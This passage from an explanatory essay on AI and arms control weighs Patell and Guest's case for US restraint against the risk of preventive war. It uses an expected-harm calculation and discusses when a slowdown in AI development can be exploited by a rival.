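Neither the United States nor China has announced a limit on how capable its frontier models may become. Their promises concern what AI may do in war, so both can keep them while racing to build better systems. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania research center Perry World House, still describes the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons as a promising area for agreement. It reports that concern about AI has produced modest progress there,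 while older arms control has weakened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Exploitation or preventive war?

Critics of restraint argue that rivals will take any concession and keep building, as the Soviet Union did when McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would serve the United States' own interest, because a preventive war would severely harm the country even if it won. They argue that the United States would have to give up only the ability to destroy its rivals, and that it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory during the Cold War.

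This argument is more persuasive the more likely a preventive war is. Suppose such a war would do the United States 1,000 units of harm, and restraint would expose it to exploitation with an expected harm of 5 units. If restraint cuts the chance of war from 3% to 1%, it prevents an average of 20 units of harm and is clearly worthwhile. If it cuts the chance from 0.3% to 0.1%, it prevents only 2. Researchers disagree about the likelihood of war by at least a factor of ten. Patell and Guest place the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

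The risk of exploitation also depends on what the government gives up. A promise not to destroy other countries doesn't slow American research, so a rival can't use it to pull ahead. The rival could still try to fool the active shields, or use the threat of war to demand further commitments. Patell and Guest therefore want researchers to focus on mechanisms that protect reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

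A slowdown is easier to exploit, because a rival that keeps working gains ground. But it also reduces the power shift problem, because a country with a smaller lead has less to gain from betrayal. In the earlier example, this could keep the gain from deceit below 2, where the types can still be told apart by a sacrifice. The benefit is lost if the rival gains the decisive advantage instead. A government should therefore be more willing to slow down if it has a lead, can see what its rival is doing and could speed up again in time.
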